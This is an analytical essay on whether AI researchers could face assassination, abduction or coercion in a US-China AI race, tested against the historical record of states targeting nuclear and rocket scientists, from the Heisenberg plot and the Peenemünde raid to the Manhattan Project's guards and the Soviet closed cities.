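# Physical Threats to AI Researchers in a Great-Power Race

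## Why AI researchers might become targets

The scientists and engineers who develop the most capable AI systems work mostly for private companies. The United States and China are furthest ahead in AI and are competing for the lead. Since 2025, a few security analysts have argued that this competition could put AI researchers in physical danger, because a government that expects to lose might kill, abduct or coerce the people building its rival's systems.

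Iskander Rehman and Kevin Frazier each argued in 2025, drawing on nuclear history, that AI researchers might become targets. States have attacked nuclear scientists since the Second World War to keep weapons out of enemy hands. The deaths continued into 2026, when Salem and Shalev, reporting for CNN, described the funeral of a young Iranian nuclear scientist whose mother said he had died in an attack. For AI, the argument is still a forecast, and neither Rehman nor Frazier describes a case in which a state has attacked an AI researcher.

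### The argument

In outline it has five steps:

1. A great power (a state able to compete for world leadership in military technology) comes to believe that advanced AI will be decisive, so that a rival who builds it first could dominate or even destroy it.
2. The rival's progress depends on a small number of people who are hard to replace.
3. Diplomacy, export controls and the other usual ways of slowing a rival look inadequate.
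4. States have attacked scientists for this sort of reason before.
5. So the government may attack AI researchers.

This argument is about what governments might attempt. A government only has to believe the first three steps to try to target researchers, and it could be wrong about all three.

In *The Battle for Brilliant Minds* (January 2025), Rehman, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, argues that AI researchers could face physical danger. Most of the article concerns hiring and immigration, but it bases both arguments on the premise that a few gifted people have driven technological change out of all proportion to their numbers. As the struggle for artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most intellectual work) comes to look existential, he writes, governments may see leading developers as "legitimate targets". An increasingly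 desperate China might then try to abduct or harm prominent scientists in the United States. Working on civilian products would not protect them, in his view, since assassins killed some Iranian scientists whose work also had civilian uses.

Rehman then applies the same reasoning to the United States. If a hostile power were clearly winning the race, American security officials might have to return to methods such as the wartime plot against the German physicist Werner Heisenberg, or Operation Paperclip, which took more than 1,600 of Nazi Germany's technical experts to the United States. He calls these episodes morally fraught and expects officials to return to such methods reluctantly. By this reasoning, a researcher in China has as much cause for worry as one in California. Mutual suspicion could also grow, because a Chinese official who reads an American analyst contemplating such methods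 has some reason to assume that American officials are contemplating them too.

Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, published *Is It Time for an AI Expert Protection Program?* on 1 July 2025, less than three weeks after Israel began killing Iranian nuclear scientists in an open military campaign. He argues that law and physical security already protect four of the inputs to AI progress (computing power, data, algorithms and energy) from foreign interference, while the fifth, talent, remains "dangerously exposed". He concludes from the Israeli attacks that governments connect expertise with power, and that killing experts can stall a country's progress. He proposes protection programmes for AI experts. He also thinks it likely that America's adversaries already keep detailed lists of the best ones, though he infers this from history and cites no such list.

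There is plenty of evidence that governments prize AI. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers that Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania commissioned with RAND, opens with the expectation that the race between the United States and China will intensify. In October 2026 President Donald Trump put his intelligence chief, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new task force on AI. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton said, according to India TV's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to ensure US maintains lead in AI*.

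But a country can want to lead in AI without believing that coming second would be ruinous. Frazier quickly infers from the stated ambitions of Xi Jinping, US Vice President JD Vance, Emmanuel Macron and Narendra Modi to lead in AI that they would "go to extreme lengths" to hold back their adversaries, though most national ambitions to lead an industry have carried no such implication. The closest thing to an official version of the stronger belief is about quantum computing. ExecutiveGov's *FBI-Led Team Protects Quantum Research From Spies, Hackers* quotes Michael Massetti, an FBI section chief, asking quantum-computing organisations to imagine a foreign adversary that sees their work as "an existential threat". The same report lists attacks on personnel among the familiar security risks.

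The second step depends on how easily someone else could take over a person's work. Frazier relies largely on how much money AI talent attracts. Investors gave billions to a start-up with almost nothing public to show, and Meta offered OpenAI staff $100 million signing bonuses, according to OpenAI's chief executive. These sums reflect what companies expect to gain from a person, but they are weak evidence of how long an AI lab (a company or institute that develops the most capable systems) would stall without that person. Frazier also points out that only about 200 researchers developed the Chinese company DeepSeek's models. That is a tiny group for a result that startled a rival country, but a very large number of people for an attacker to remove.

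Neither author shows that governments have run out of alternatives. A government worried about a rival's AI can restrict chip sales, break into networks or consider preventive sabotage, which damages the project before it yields a decisive advantage. It can also hire the rival's researchers, as Rehman mainly recommends. Hiring moves their skills from the rival's lab to its own, with little risk of starting a war. Diplomacy is still possible but looks less promising. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that Trump said on 29 September 2026 that he did not want to work with Xi on governing the technology.

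### Kinds of harm and their sources

Killing a researcher deprives a rival of that person's skills, while abduction can also give the attacker those skills. A captive brings tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pass on by working together and that documents do not capture. A state that has fallen behind would therefore gain more from abducting a researcher than from killing one, provided that it could make the captive work.

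Coercion uses threats and leaves the researcher in place. For example, Rehman writes that Chinese or Russian intelligence services might extort scientists who have emigrated by threatening their relatives, so he wants the United States to let selected foreign scientists bring their families with them.

Someone who plans to abduct or threaten a researcher needs surveillance first. Rehman calls it ominous that China has begun developing "Supermind," a platform to track millions of information technology specialists and AI scientists around the world. A recruiter would also want this database, so it is weak evidence of violent intent. American officials are more immediately concerned about espionage against the labs. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting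 US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). Theft may give researchers some protection, since an intelligence service that is learning from a lab has a reason to leave the lab's staff alone.

Detention usually requires legal power over the person, so it tends to come from the researcher's own government or a country the researcher is visiting. Frazier reasons, for example, that the United States could have delayed DeepSeek by monitoring those of its researchers who had spent time at US academic institutions and impeding their return to China. This group included about fifty people, roughly a quarter of the company's researchers. Frazier says he does not endorse the tactic.

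Researchers can face these harms from their own government as well as from a rival state. Frazier recounts that by 1929 the Soviet government had opened a file on the geneticist Nikolai Vavilov because it feared he was conspiring with its domestic opponents. Soviet officials seized him on a research trip in 1940, and he never appeared in public again. Iranian nuclear scientists have faced both dangers at once. In an article summarised by CISAC, a Stanford University research centre, under the title *Stop killing Iranian nuclear scientists*, Siegfried Hecker and Abbas Milani describe four decades of intimidation and prison terms at the hands of Iran's government, followed by assassination attempts that observers often attribute to Israel. A race could make the domestic danger worse, because a government that sees its researchers as strategic assets has a motive to watch them and stop them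 leaving.

Private individuals might attack AI researchers even without a great-power race. An April 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, places possible violence over AI in a long line of attacks on people whom the attackers blamed for a technology. One such attacker was Theodore Kaczynski, who spent 17 years sending bombs to computer scientists, geneticists and airline executives. The five-step argument does not cover such people, whose motive is grievance, but they complicate attribution, the work of establishing who was behind an attack. A state can pass off a killing as the act of a disturbed loner, and investigators may need years to tell the two apart, if they ever do.

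### The record of attacks on scientists

The broadest evidence that states have targeted scientists before comes from Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark, political scientists at the Georgia Institute of Technology. They use the term "scientist targeting" for cases in which a state captures, threatens, injures or kills scientists to stop an adversary from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. The term extends naturally to other technologies that a state fears. Their June 2025 Georgia Tech article, *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops*, reports nearly 100 instances from 1944 through 2025. At least four states acted against scientists in nine national nuclear programmes. The United States and Israel allegedly carried out the most attacks, and Britain and the Soviet Union also carried out some. Since 1950, scientists working for Egypt, Iran and Iraq have been targeted most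 often.

An earlier count from the same project was much lower, at 48 cases. Whitlark gave that figure in a talk at the University of Notre Dame, when the research was still "brand new", according to NDISC, the university's international security centre. She said 48 was a small number if killing scientists works and a large one otherwise. The earlier count covered only killings, while the later one also includes captures, threats and injuries, and runs through the Israeli campaign of June 2025. These differences probably account for most of the gap.

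Even the deaths in a single episode are hard to count. Jordan and Whitlark wrote in June 2025 that at least 14 scientists had reportedly died in the Israeli operation. The Israeli military named eleven, and the Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* reaches almost 20 by adding names from the press. Frazier's summary of the history is less precise than its sources. He cites Jordan and Whitlark's definition but puts the total at more than 100. He also writes that a member of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, urged its scientific leader, Robert Oppenheimer, to consider having a German physicist assassinated. The surviving letter proposed a kidnapping, and the plan to kill the physicist came later.

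The data in "Targeting the Talent" have important limits. They had not yet appeared in a peer-reviewed study in February 2026, when Jordan's curriculum vitae still listed the paper as work in progress. Many of the entries must rest on allegation, since the attackers mostly worked in secret. The list also can't show how often governments considered an attack and held back, so it can't be used to estimate the probability that AI researchers will be targeted next. In addition, the three countries whose scientists suffered most after 1950 were not great powers. The list does show that several governments, including democracies, have been willing to attack scientists over some eighty years.

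Jordan and Whitlark are sceptical that killing nuclear scientists works. Supporters expect it to remove expertise, frighten other scientists away and warn foreigners not to help. Jordan and Whitlark accept that it may delay a nuclear programme but think it unlikely to end one. They note that Iran may have thousands more scientists. The dead can also become martyrs, and public anger can strengthen a government that then pursues the weapon harder.

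### Desperation

States attack nuclear scientists even though the gains are doubtful. William Tobey wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in January 2012 that such attacks are "products of desperation". In *Nuclear scientists as assassination targets* (2012), he argued that a state tries to kill another country's nuclear scientists when it faces an apparent threat to its existence and sees no military or diplomatic way to deal with it.

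The updated version, Tobey (2020), explains that once the harm from doing nothing seems infinite to a government, doubts about the quality of its intelligence or the consequences of acting no longer restrain it. Tobey predicts, without defending it, that law and ethics probably won't restrain it either. Such a government can decide to act even when the expected benefits are small. At best it gains some delay. It may also scare off other scientists, and it can deny responsibility, which perhaps makes retaliation less likely than it would be after an open military strike.

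But Tobey also lists many drawbacks to assassination. The attacker has to know whose skills the programme will need next, which is much harder than knowing who is famous. In a mature programme, engineers and technicians may matter more than scientists. Even Manhattan Project physicists who had studied under Heisenberg overestimated his role in the German effort. Killings also make a programme more secretive, give its government a pretext to shut out international inspectors, harden that government's negotiating position, and may provoke revenge. Nuclear weapons programmes involve hundreds of key people, so killing a few will not stop a programme. Tobey concludes that a prudent state would consider assassination only if it had solid evidence that a hostile power was running a covert weapons programme, deterrence could not restrain that power, and there was no credible prospect of a diplomatic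 solution.

The statements governments have made about AI express a wish to lead the world, which falls well short of desperation by that standard. A government might become desperate if it believed, even mistakenly, that its rival was months away from an advantage nobody could counter.

Israel's June 2025 campaign fits Tobey's account less well than the earlier covert killings do. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities and scientists at the same time and immediately claimed responsibility, so it had other military options and did not rely on deniability. It may have been desperate about the Iranian programme as a whole. But once a state has decided on open war, killing scientists adds comparatively little to the retaliation it already expects. This suggests that AI researchers could also come under attack in a great-power war that began over something else. Rehman and Frazier do not separate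 this second route from the first.

Four questions, which follow from Tobey's analysis, make it possible to compare the historical cases with one another and with AI:

- **What did the attacker fear?** The nearer the fear came to national destruction, the better the case fits the argument about AI, and the attacker's belief counts here even where it was mistaken.
- **What alternatives did it have?** Bombing, sanctions, negotiation and recruitment all compete with assassination. A state that attacked scientists while other means were available weakens the claim that only desperation leads there.
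- **What retaliation did it risk?** An attacker that expected no serious reply tells us little about how a great power would behave towards another that can strike back.
- **What did the attack achieve?** The useful measure is time lost to the programme compared with what would have happened anyway. Germany in 1944 was nowhere near a bomb, so Heisenberg's death would have gained the Allies almost nothing.

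## German scientists in the Second World War

The clearest case of great powers targeting each other's scientists comes from the Second World War. The Americans considered kidnapping Heisenberg and later sent a man to shoot him if necessary. The British bombed the homes of Germany's rocket engineers. When Germany collapsed, the victors competed to capture its specialists. Historians know far more about these episodes than about most later ones, because several participants told their stories and the German files have been open since the war.

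### From kidnapping to killing

In the autumn of 1942 Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian-born physicist in the United States, feared that Heisenberg was building an atomic bomb for Hitler. He discussed it with Hans Bethe, another émigré physicist, and then wrote to Oppenheimer, suggesting that the best thing to do was "to organize a kidnapping of Heisenberg in Switzerland". American and British officials ignored the idea for more than a year. Tobey takes the quotation from Thomas Powers's history *Heisenberg's War* (1993).

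The proposal assumed that Germany had nobody else like Heisenberg. Oppenheimer still thought so in 1944, when he called Heisenberg's position in German physics "essentially unique" and said that anyone building a bomb in Germany would be desperate to have him.

The idea came back because of a sketch that Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, brought with him when he escaped from occupied Denmark in September 1943. Heisenberg had given it to him two years earlier, and Bohr believed it showed a bomb. At the end of December he explained it to a group at Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's weapons laboratory. According to a letter Powers wrote to the *New York Review of Books* after it reviewed Weisskopf's memoirs in 1991, Bethe and the others immediately saw that the sketch showed a reactor, a device that releases nuclear energy slowly. Bethe remembered wondering whether the Germans wanted "to throw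 a reactor down on London". Oppenheimer formally assured General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, that the sketch did not show a workable weapon, but Groves still decided to act against the German programme.

By February 1944 officers of the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the American wartime intelligence agency, were planning to seize Heisenberg in Switzerland and to kill him if the Germans were about to recapture him. The plan was so dangerous for Heisenberg that Tobey doubts the planners cared much whether he survived. They could not find him and put the plan aside. Tobey describes no single decision to replace kidnapping with murder, but killing, at first a fallback, was the main option by the end of the year.

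### Zurich, December 1944

In November 1944 the OSS learned that Heisenberg would soon visit Switzerland. It sent Moe Berg, an intelligence officer and former professional baseball catcher. On 18 December Berg sat in a Zurich lecture hall with a pistol, posing as a Swiss physics student and listening for key words in German, as Smithsonian magazine's *The Baseball Player-Turned-Spy Who Went Undercover* describes.

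Accounts differ on what Berg was supposed to judge, though the decision was apparently his alone. In Tobey's version, Berg had to put Heisenberg out of action if Heisenberg gave evidence that the German bomb was close to completion. The Nuclear Museum, an American museum of atomic history, describes a much looser test, under which any indication that the Germans were working on a bomb would have been enough. Heisenberg was working on nuclear energy, so a stray remark about uranium could have met the looser test but fallen well short of the stricter one.

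Berg heard nothing that alarmed him and left the pistol in his pocket. At a dinner later that week, Heisenberg lamented that Germany was going to lose the war. (According to Rehman, he said something similar to Berg on a walk after the lecture.) The remark effectively ended American interest in killing him. It was weak evidence that he was not close to building a bomb, since a scientist can expect his country to lose even when his own work is going well, but someone about to give Hitler an atomic bomb would presumably have been more hopeful.

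The Americans already had better evidence than this. Earlier in 1944 Berg had interviewed two Italian physicists, Edoardo Amaldi and Gian Carlo Wick, who suspected that a German bomb would take at least a decade. According to War History Online, a popular history site, American investigators had also found evidence in Strasbourg that Germany probably could not build one. Bethe said in 1993 that the kidnapping may have made sense when he and Weisskopf suggested it, but that by 1944 "it made no sense". A 1994 Federation of American Scientists newsletter claims that British atomic scientists had learned by the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb, but that they made little effort to tell their American colleagues, who did not accept what they were told. None of this ruled out a bomb, and Groves and the OSS would not accept the remaining doubt.

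In 1945 the Allies captured German scientists and their papers and learned that the Germans had long since given up on a bomb and had spent the last three years of the war on an experimental reactor, without much success. According to Time's review of Powers's book, serious weapons work ended in June 1942, when Heisenberg told Albert Speer, Hitler's minister for war production, that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war. Weisskopf wrote his letter a few months later, so the kidnapping proposal was already out of date when Oppenheimer received it. By the time Berg reached Zurich, the danger he was there to prevent had ended about two and a half years earlier.

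The reason Germany gave up on the bomb is still disputed. Powers believes that Heisenberg deliberately steered officials away from it. The physicist Jeremy Bernstein replied that Heisenberg was not very good at this kind of engineering and had made no serious estimate before Hiroshima of how much uranium a bomb would need. Another physicist, Robert March, added in the same exchange that the work was scattered among many laboratories under three funding agencies, and that in 1940 the German high command expected the war to be over by 1943. If Bernstein and March are right, killing Heisenberg would have changed almost nothing, but if Powers is right, killing him early enough could have made a German bomb more likely by removing the man who was advising against it.

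A shooting in Zurich might also have looked like a success, because Germany would have surrendered five months later without an atomic bomb and the OSS could have taken some of the credit. It is hard to learn from such killings because, when a feared weapon never appears, the attacker can easily conclude that the attack worked.

### The raid on Peenemünde

Unlike the plot against Heisenberg, the British attack on Peenemünde did kill scientists. Peenemünde was the research centre on the Baltic coast where Germany was developing the V-2, the ballistic missile it later fired at London. On the night of 17 August 1943 the Royal Air Force sent nearly 600 bombers there. The raid's primary objective was to kill as many of the rocket programme's staff as possible by bombing their living quarters, and its secondary objective was to destroy the laboratories and the research.

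Misplaced target markers led about a third of the first bombers to hit a nearby forced-labour camp, where they killed at least 500 enslaved workers. The rest destroyed most of the staff housing, but well-built shelters saved the great majority of the 4,000 people there. About 170 of them died, including Walter Thiel, who had supplied the decisive ideas for the V-2's engine, and Erich Walther, chief engineer of the rocket factory. The British lost 40 aircraft and more than 200 airmen.

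Estimates of the delay range from almost nothing to about two months. Joseph Goebbels, the German propaganda minister, put it at six to eight weeks, and Walter Dornberger, the general who ran the rocket programme, at four to six. Britain's official historians considered Dornberger's figure anecdotal, but allowed that the attacks on Peenemünde and other sites together might have delayed the V-2 campaign by two months. The US Strategic Bombing Survey called the raid "not effective" in 1945, although its investigators could not visit Soviet-occupied Peenemünde. The historian Adam Tooze judged it highly successful because Germany had to move missile production to central Germany. That benefit came from the threat to the buildings. Test launches resumed on 6 October, seven weeks after Thiel's death.

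Thiel may have died too late for his death to matter much. Wellerstein (2012), a historian of nuclear weapons, suggests in *Assassination as Non-Proliferation* that the effect of losing a leading scientist depends heavily on timing. He thinks that if Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence had all died in 1943 or 1944, the United States would probably not have had a bomb by August 1945. Much of what they knew was not on paper, and they kept up the morale of thousands of people. In 1941 others could perhaps have taken their places, and by July 1945 the work was mostly done. This is informed guesswork, but it fits Peenemünde, where the engine already existed and the remaining problems were design faults and the difficulty of mass production. The official historians thought that the two deaths might have slowed the repair of those faults, but they could not say by how much.

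The Georgia Tech count of attacks on scientists begins in 1944, so it doesn't include the raid. But the raid is one of the clearest examples of a great power setting out to kill a rival's technical staff, and the British carried it out as part of an ordinary bombing campaign.

### Capture

The Allies got much more from the scientists they captured. In the autumn of 1943 General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, proposed a special intelligence unit under the Manhattan Project. His memo, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, recommended starting with interviews of prominent scientists in Italy. The unit, called Alsos, followed the Allied armies across Europe. According to the Science History Institute's *Hunting the Nazi Nuclear Hoard*, its orders were to find scientists, records, nuclear material and research sites, and to keep the Soviets from learning about any of it. Its leaders had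 not ruled out kidnapping or assassination. In 1944 its commander, Boris Pash, was chasing the French chemist Frédéric Joliot-Curie near Paris. Washington had warned him that any delay "might cost us tremendous losses, or even the war".

Alsos could answer the question Berg took to Zurich, which was whether Germany was close to an atomic bomb. McDonnell, reviewing a history of American nuclear intelligence in Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable*, argues that the Americans could be confident there was no German bomb only after they gained access to German scientists. If Berg had shot Heisenberg, they would have lost one of the people best able to tell them.

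From the summer of 1945, the British held ten German scientists, including Heisenberg, at Farm Hall, a country house near Huntingdon, and secretly recorded their conversations. In *War on Heisenberg*, a review of the published transcripts, the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Max Perutz thought the recordings finally settled whether the Germans had been unwilling or unable to build a bomb. Other accounts are more careful. *What Did the Nazis Know about the Manhattan Project* (2013) points to signs that the prisoners suspected the microphones, and notes that they were trying to come to terms with their own part in the war. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* recounts a claim by Samuel Goudsmit, scientific leader of Alsos, that the prisoners worked out a shared story in which they had only ever wanted a peaceful reactor.

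The transcripts are better evidence of the Germans' progress than of their intentions. When the prisoners heard about Hiroshima, Heisenberg asked whether the announcement had used the word uranium. He was told it had not, and said the weapon had nothing to do with atoms. Someone who had been close to building such a bomb would be unlikely to have reacted this way.

Captured scientists could also work for their captors. Rehman credits the Germans who came to the United States under Operation Paperclip with a leading role in American rocketry and space technology, and says they also advanced the country's chemical and biological weapons programmes. Wernher von Braun's house at Peenemünde stood in the area that the last wave of British bombers attacked. He survived, went to the United States, and later led the design of the rocket that carried Americans to the Moon. If he had died in 1943, the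 Allies might have delayed the V-2 by a few weeks, but the United States would have lost decades of his work.

The Soviet Union removed German specialists by force in 1946. Rehman quotes a historian's description of one operation in which Soviet troops accepted no excuses and put about three thousand scientists, engineers and craftsmen on eastbound trains with their families and possessions. Rehman writes that by the late 1940s hundreds of Germans were working on the Soviet nuclear programme at a secret institute near Sukhumi, in Georgia. Taking whole teams also preserved some of the tacit knowledge that a person might lose working alone among strangers.

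The victors could take so many scientists only because their armies occupied Germany. While Germany was still fighting, the OSS tried to abduct one man and could not locate him. This seriously limits any comparison with a race between two great powers at peace, neither of which controls the other's territory.

Physics World's *Secret files reveal plan to kidnap Bohr* reports that British intelligence documents describe a Soviet plan to seize Bohr in late 1945, after he had returned to Copenhagen. The documents are a British account of Soviet intentions, and Bohr remained free. If they are accurate, the Soviet Union was considering abducting a scientist from a country it was not at war with, because he had worked on the atomic bomb, which it did not have.

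### Fear, alternatives and retaliation

The fear behind the American plot against Heisenberg was close to the one in the argument about AI. The Americans sincerely believed that Hitler might get a weapon capable of deciding the war, though they were wrong about his progress. The British feared that weapons developed at Peenemünde would be used to bombard their cities, a grave threat but well short of national destruction. By 1946 neither the United States nor the Soviet Union faced any threat from German science, yet they took thousands of people to gain an advantage over each other, which suggests that states need a much weaker reason to capture scientists than to assassinate them.

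Diplomacy and trade restrictions were useless against an enemy already at war. The Allies did have military alternatives. They bombed German laboratories, and commandos attacked the plant in occupied Norway that produced heavy water for the German reactor work. Tobey argues that they still felt desperate because they could not measure the damage or be sure they had found every site. At Peenemünde, the British attacked both people and buildings in one night. Desperation explains the mission to Zurich fairly well, but it explains little about the Peenemünde raid, which was one operation in a long air war.

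Allied operations against German scientists achieved little for the effort involved. The plot against Heisenberg gained nothing. The Peenemünde raid may have delayed the German rocket programme by several weeks, but it killed many forced labourers. Only capturing scientists brought a large and lasting benefit, and most of that came after the war.

Total war had also removed the usual fear of retaliation. Germany was already attacking the Allies with almost everything it had, so killing Heisenberg would have given it little new reason or means to hurt them. A murder in Zurich would have given Switzerland a fresh grievance, but Switzerland was a small neutral country and no threat to the United States. The United States and China are not at war today, so either government would risk starting one by killing the other's scientists. Even in 1943 the danger ran in both directions. Wellerstein recounts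 that Groves feared the enemy might try to assassinate his own leading scientists and gave about half a dozen of them protection.

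## How the nuclear powers guarded their own scientists

Groves's letters and the official histories record how he guarded his leading scientists from 1943 onwards. Many of his precautions also let the Army watch the people it was protecting. The Soviet Union, which began building its own secret weapons cities in 1946, relied much more on confinement and surveillance.

### Guards, drivers and false names

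In *Oppenheimer's Travel Guidance*, a letter of 29 July 1943, Groves asked Oppenheimer not to fly at all, because "the time saved is not worth the risk". He also asked him not to drive more than a few miles, not to travel lonely roads without protection, and to take a guard, paid for by the government, when driving around town, especially after dark. Enemy agents were only one of the dangers Groves had in mind. The requests about flying and long drives make most sense as precautions against accidents, which could also have left the project without its laboratory director.

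Army counterintelligence agents served as the guards. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history, they accompanied four physicists almost continuously: Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Arthur Compton, who directed the project's Chicago laboratory. They guarded other scientists at intervals. The Army colonel who first organised the project's security suggested that the guards also drive the scientists, which would hide the guards' purpose and make accidents less likely. Compton's guard, a former Chicago policeman, travelled as his special assistant. Fermi's guard was John Baudino, a recent law graduate who moved to Los Alamos with his wife and daughter. He and Fermi became good friends, according to the Nuclear Museum's *John M. Baudino*.

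Prominent scientists also used false names when they travelled. Oppenheimer was "James Oberhelm", as the US Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* recounts, and Bohr was "Nicholas Baker". Security agents followed Bohr and his son on Groves's orders. *Bohr's Safety* (Lansdale, 1944), a memo by the project's head of security, passed on one agent's complaint that the pair ignored traffic lights and walked along "as if they were walking in the woods". They had once crossed a busy junction diagonally against a red light, and another agent had to block half the traffic with his car. The agents' job was to monitor Bohr, but on that occasion they may well have saved him from serious injury. Lansdale asked a colleague to suggest, tactfully, that the Bohrs be more careful.

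At least one officer wanted to combine protection and surveillance. In June 1943 Boris Pash, who later commanded Alsos, was investigating Soviet espionage at Lawrence's laboratory in Berkeley, California. He reported that Oppenheimer might still have ties to the Communist Party, and recommended giving him a stern warning and two bodyguards. Officials would tell Oppenheimer that the guards were there to protect him from Axis agents, but the guards would be trained counterintelligence agents who would also "keep a check on Oppenheimer".

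Groves ordered Oppenheimer's clearance on 15 July and a few days later called him "absolutely essential to the project". He wrote his letter about guards on 29 July. Oppenheimer got a bodyguard from counterintelligence. This doesn't prove that Groves accepted the rest of Pash's advice, but an agent who went everywhere with Oppenheimer would almost certainly have noticed whom he met.

Guarding individuals was a small part of the security work. The Army's counterintelligence detachment for the Manhattan Project began in December 1943 with 162 officers and enlisted agents and had 309 by January 1945, according to Tagg (2013), *CIC Detachment Organized for Manhattan Project, December 18, 1943*. The U.S. Army's *CIC Detachment ensures success of Manhattan Project* credits Lansdale's operation with 400,000 background investigations. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project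 Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*, citing the official history, reports that agents also handled more than 1,500 leaks of information. Most of the leaks they investigated came from carelessness or ignorance.

### The isolation of Los Alamos

Groves originally wanted the Los Alamos scientists to be military officers. Many of the people Oppenheimer was trying to recruit objected so strongly that Groves backed down, but he got much of the control he wanted in other ways. Military police guarded the gates. One fence enclosed the technical area, and a second enclosed the whole community. Until the autumn of 1944, residents could leave the immediate vicinity only in emergencies, and after that they still could not visit Santa Fe or Albuquerque. Scientists needed Oppenheimer's authority and clearance from the security office to visit another laboratory.

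From December 1943, censors read all private mail. According to the Nuclear Museum, residents had to hand in their letters unsealed. Security staff also listened to some long-distance telephone calls.

The main purpose of these rules was to keep information secret. They must also have made the scientists harder for an attacker to reach, but it is hard to say how much that mattered because no attacker is known to have tried. Project leaders found no evidence of German or Japanese espionage during the war and no definite case of enemy sabotage. The closest thing to an enemy attack was apparently an accident in March 1945, when a Japanese balloon carrying bombs drifted into a power line and briefly shut down the reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, though the bombs did not go off.

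The serious leaks came from people the Army had cleared to work at Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist on the British team, gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the bomb's design. Theodore Hall, the youngest scientist there, supplied material that confirmed and added to what Fuchs had sent. Neither knew the other was spying, and project security did not learn of either until after the war. Tagg credits the counterintelligence detachment with protecting the "War's Best Kept Secret", although it was kept only from Germany and Japan.

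Some of the scientists thought secrecy also slowed the work. Groves insisted on compartmentalisation, which meant telling people only what they needed to know for their jobs. Leo Szilard, a physicist and one of the policy's fiercest critics, told Congress after the war that, by his estimate, the project could have had a key material for the bomb 18 months earlier without it. Others criticised the policy more mildly, but at least one senior physicist left Los Alamos over it. Edward Condon quit after a month, saying the policy was like doing an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back". An adversary that frightens a programme into tighter secrecy may therefore slow it down without hurting anyone.

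Security officers also controlled people who had already left the project. When they identified suspected spies at Berkeley, the laboratory dismissed them, and when possible the Army drafted them into harmless posts where it could keep watching them. One man dismissed from the Chicago laboratory was a reserve officer, and the Army posted him to northern Canada. After officials found secret papers in his baggage, they had him transferred to the Pacific, where he would have no chance to pass on what he knew.

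### The Soviet closed cities

The Soviet programme began under Lavrenti Beria, the head of Stalin's secret police, whose generals held key management posts in the research institutes and factories. Between 1946 and 1957 the Soviet Union founded ten closed cities for nuclear work, according to the physicist Oleg Bukharin in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*. The cities did not appear on maps, and official documents called them by a nearby town's name and a number. Sarov, the first weapons laboratory, lay inside a double-fenced restricted area of 232 square kilometres. A 1947 decree gave it 1,400 guards. Visitors to another zone outside the fence could not stay overnight, hunt or pick mushrooms.

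The planners chose remote forests partly to hide the closed cities from spies and partly to help them survive an atomic attack. The location protected the scientists against such an attack, along with the factories and everything else inside the fence. But the rules for residents were meant to stop foreign intelligence services from recruiting them.

New arrivals signed an agreement not to reveal anything that might help an outsider find the city, including the names of nearby rivers and lakes. They could not make personal telephone calls outside the city, and censors read their mail. At first they could leave only on official business or, rarely, for medical treatment or a family emergency. The security director had to approve every trip, and his officers checked how long it lasted. By 1954 selected workers could go away on holiday, but those who stayed in the city received a bonus of half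 a month's pay. In 1957 all residents got passes that let them leave for a day whenever they liked.

Bukharin points out that the Soviet Union had a credible nuclear deterrent by then. Perhaps the loss of a single scientist or secret no longer seemed so dangerous. The deaths of Stalin and Beria in 1953 are at least as good an explanation, since the secret police lost much of their hold over the nuclear programme soon afterwards.

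Yuli Khariton, a leading weapons designer at Sarov, remembered that "Beria's people were everywhere". Sarov was an extreme case of a system that ran through Soviet industry. *Soviet state security and the regime of secrecy* (Lezina, 2020) describes a "double presence" of the secret police in enterprises and institutes. State security also controlled access to secret documents and used this power to screen out people it considered politically undesirable, so a scientist who lost its trust could be forced out of their career.

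Andrei Sakharov, one of the Soviet Union's most important weapons physicists and later its best-known dissident, spent 19 years at a place he called the Installation. In his memoirs, quoted on sakharov.space, a website about his life, he describes "almost never leaving" it and hardly talking to anyone, even relatives. He spent so little that by 1969 he had saved 139,000 roubles, more than an ordinary person could earn in a century, and he gave it all away. In his first years there he lived beside a labour camp. The site also quotes his recollection that lines of prisoners passed his curtained windows every morning with guard dogs behind them.

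For most people in the Soviet programme, their own government was probably a greater danger than any foreign assassin. The state treated the knowledge of the prisoners who built the closed cities as a danger too. When they finished, it sent them to remote northern camps to serve out their sentences, and it did not allow any of them back to central Russia until 1955, when it let some return. The staff of the nuclear plants were better off but still afraid. Mikhail Gladyshev, who ran part of a plutonium plant, recalled a double risk of "losing health and losing freedom".

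### Qian Xuesen

In the United States, Oppenheimer kept his post in 1943 because Groves needed him. In 1950, American officials began to suspect Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket and jet propulsion expert at the California Institute of Technology, and his case ended very differently.

Qian had worked for the American military effort during the Second World War. Rehman writes that Qian served on the government's Scientific Advisory Board and went to Germany to question captured specialists, including Wernher von Braun. During the postwar anti-communist scare, he faced what Rehman calls a false accusation of espionage. The American government no longer trusted him, but it confined him from 1950 to 1955 and stopped him from going to China. Rehman's statement that the United States expelled him in 1955 is therefore misleading.

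When Qian Xuesen was free to leave the United States, he sailed from Los Angeles with his wife and two American-born children, vowing never to return. He founded China's ballistic missile and space programmes. Dan Kimball, a former secretary of the US Navy, later called deporting him "the stupidest thing this country ever did".

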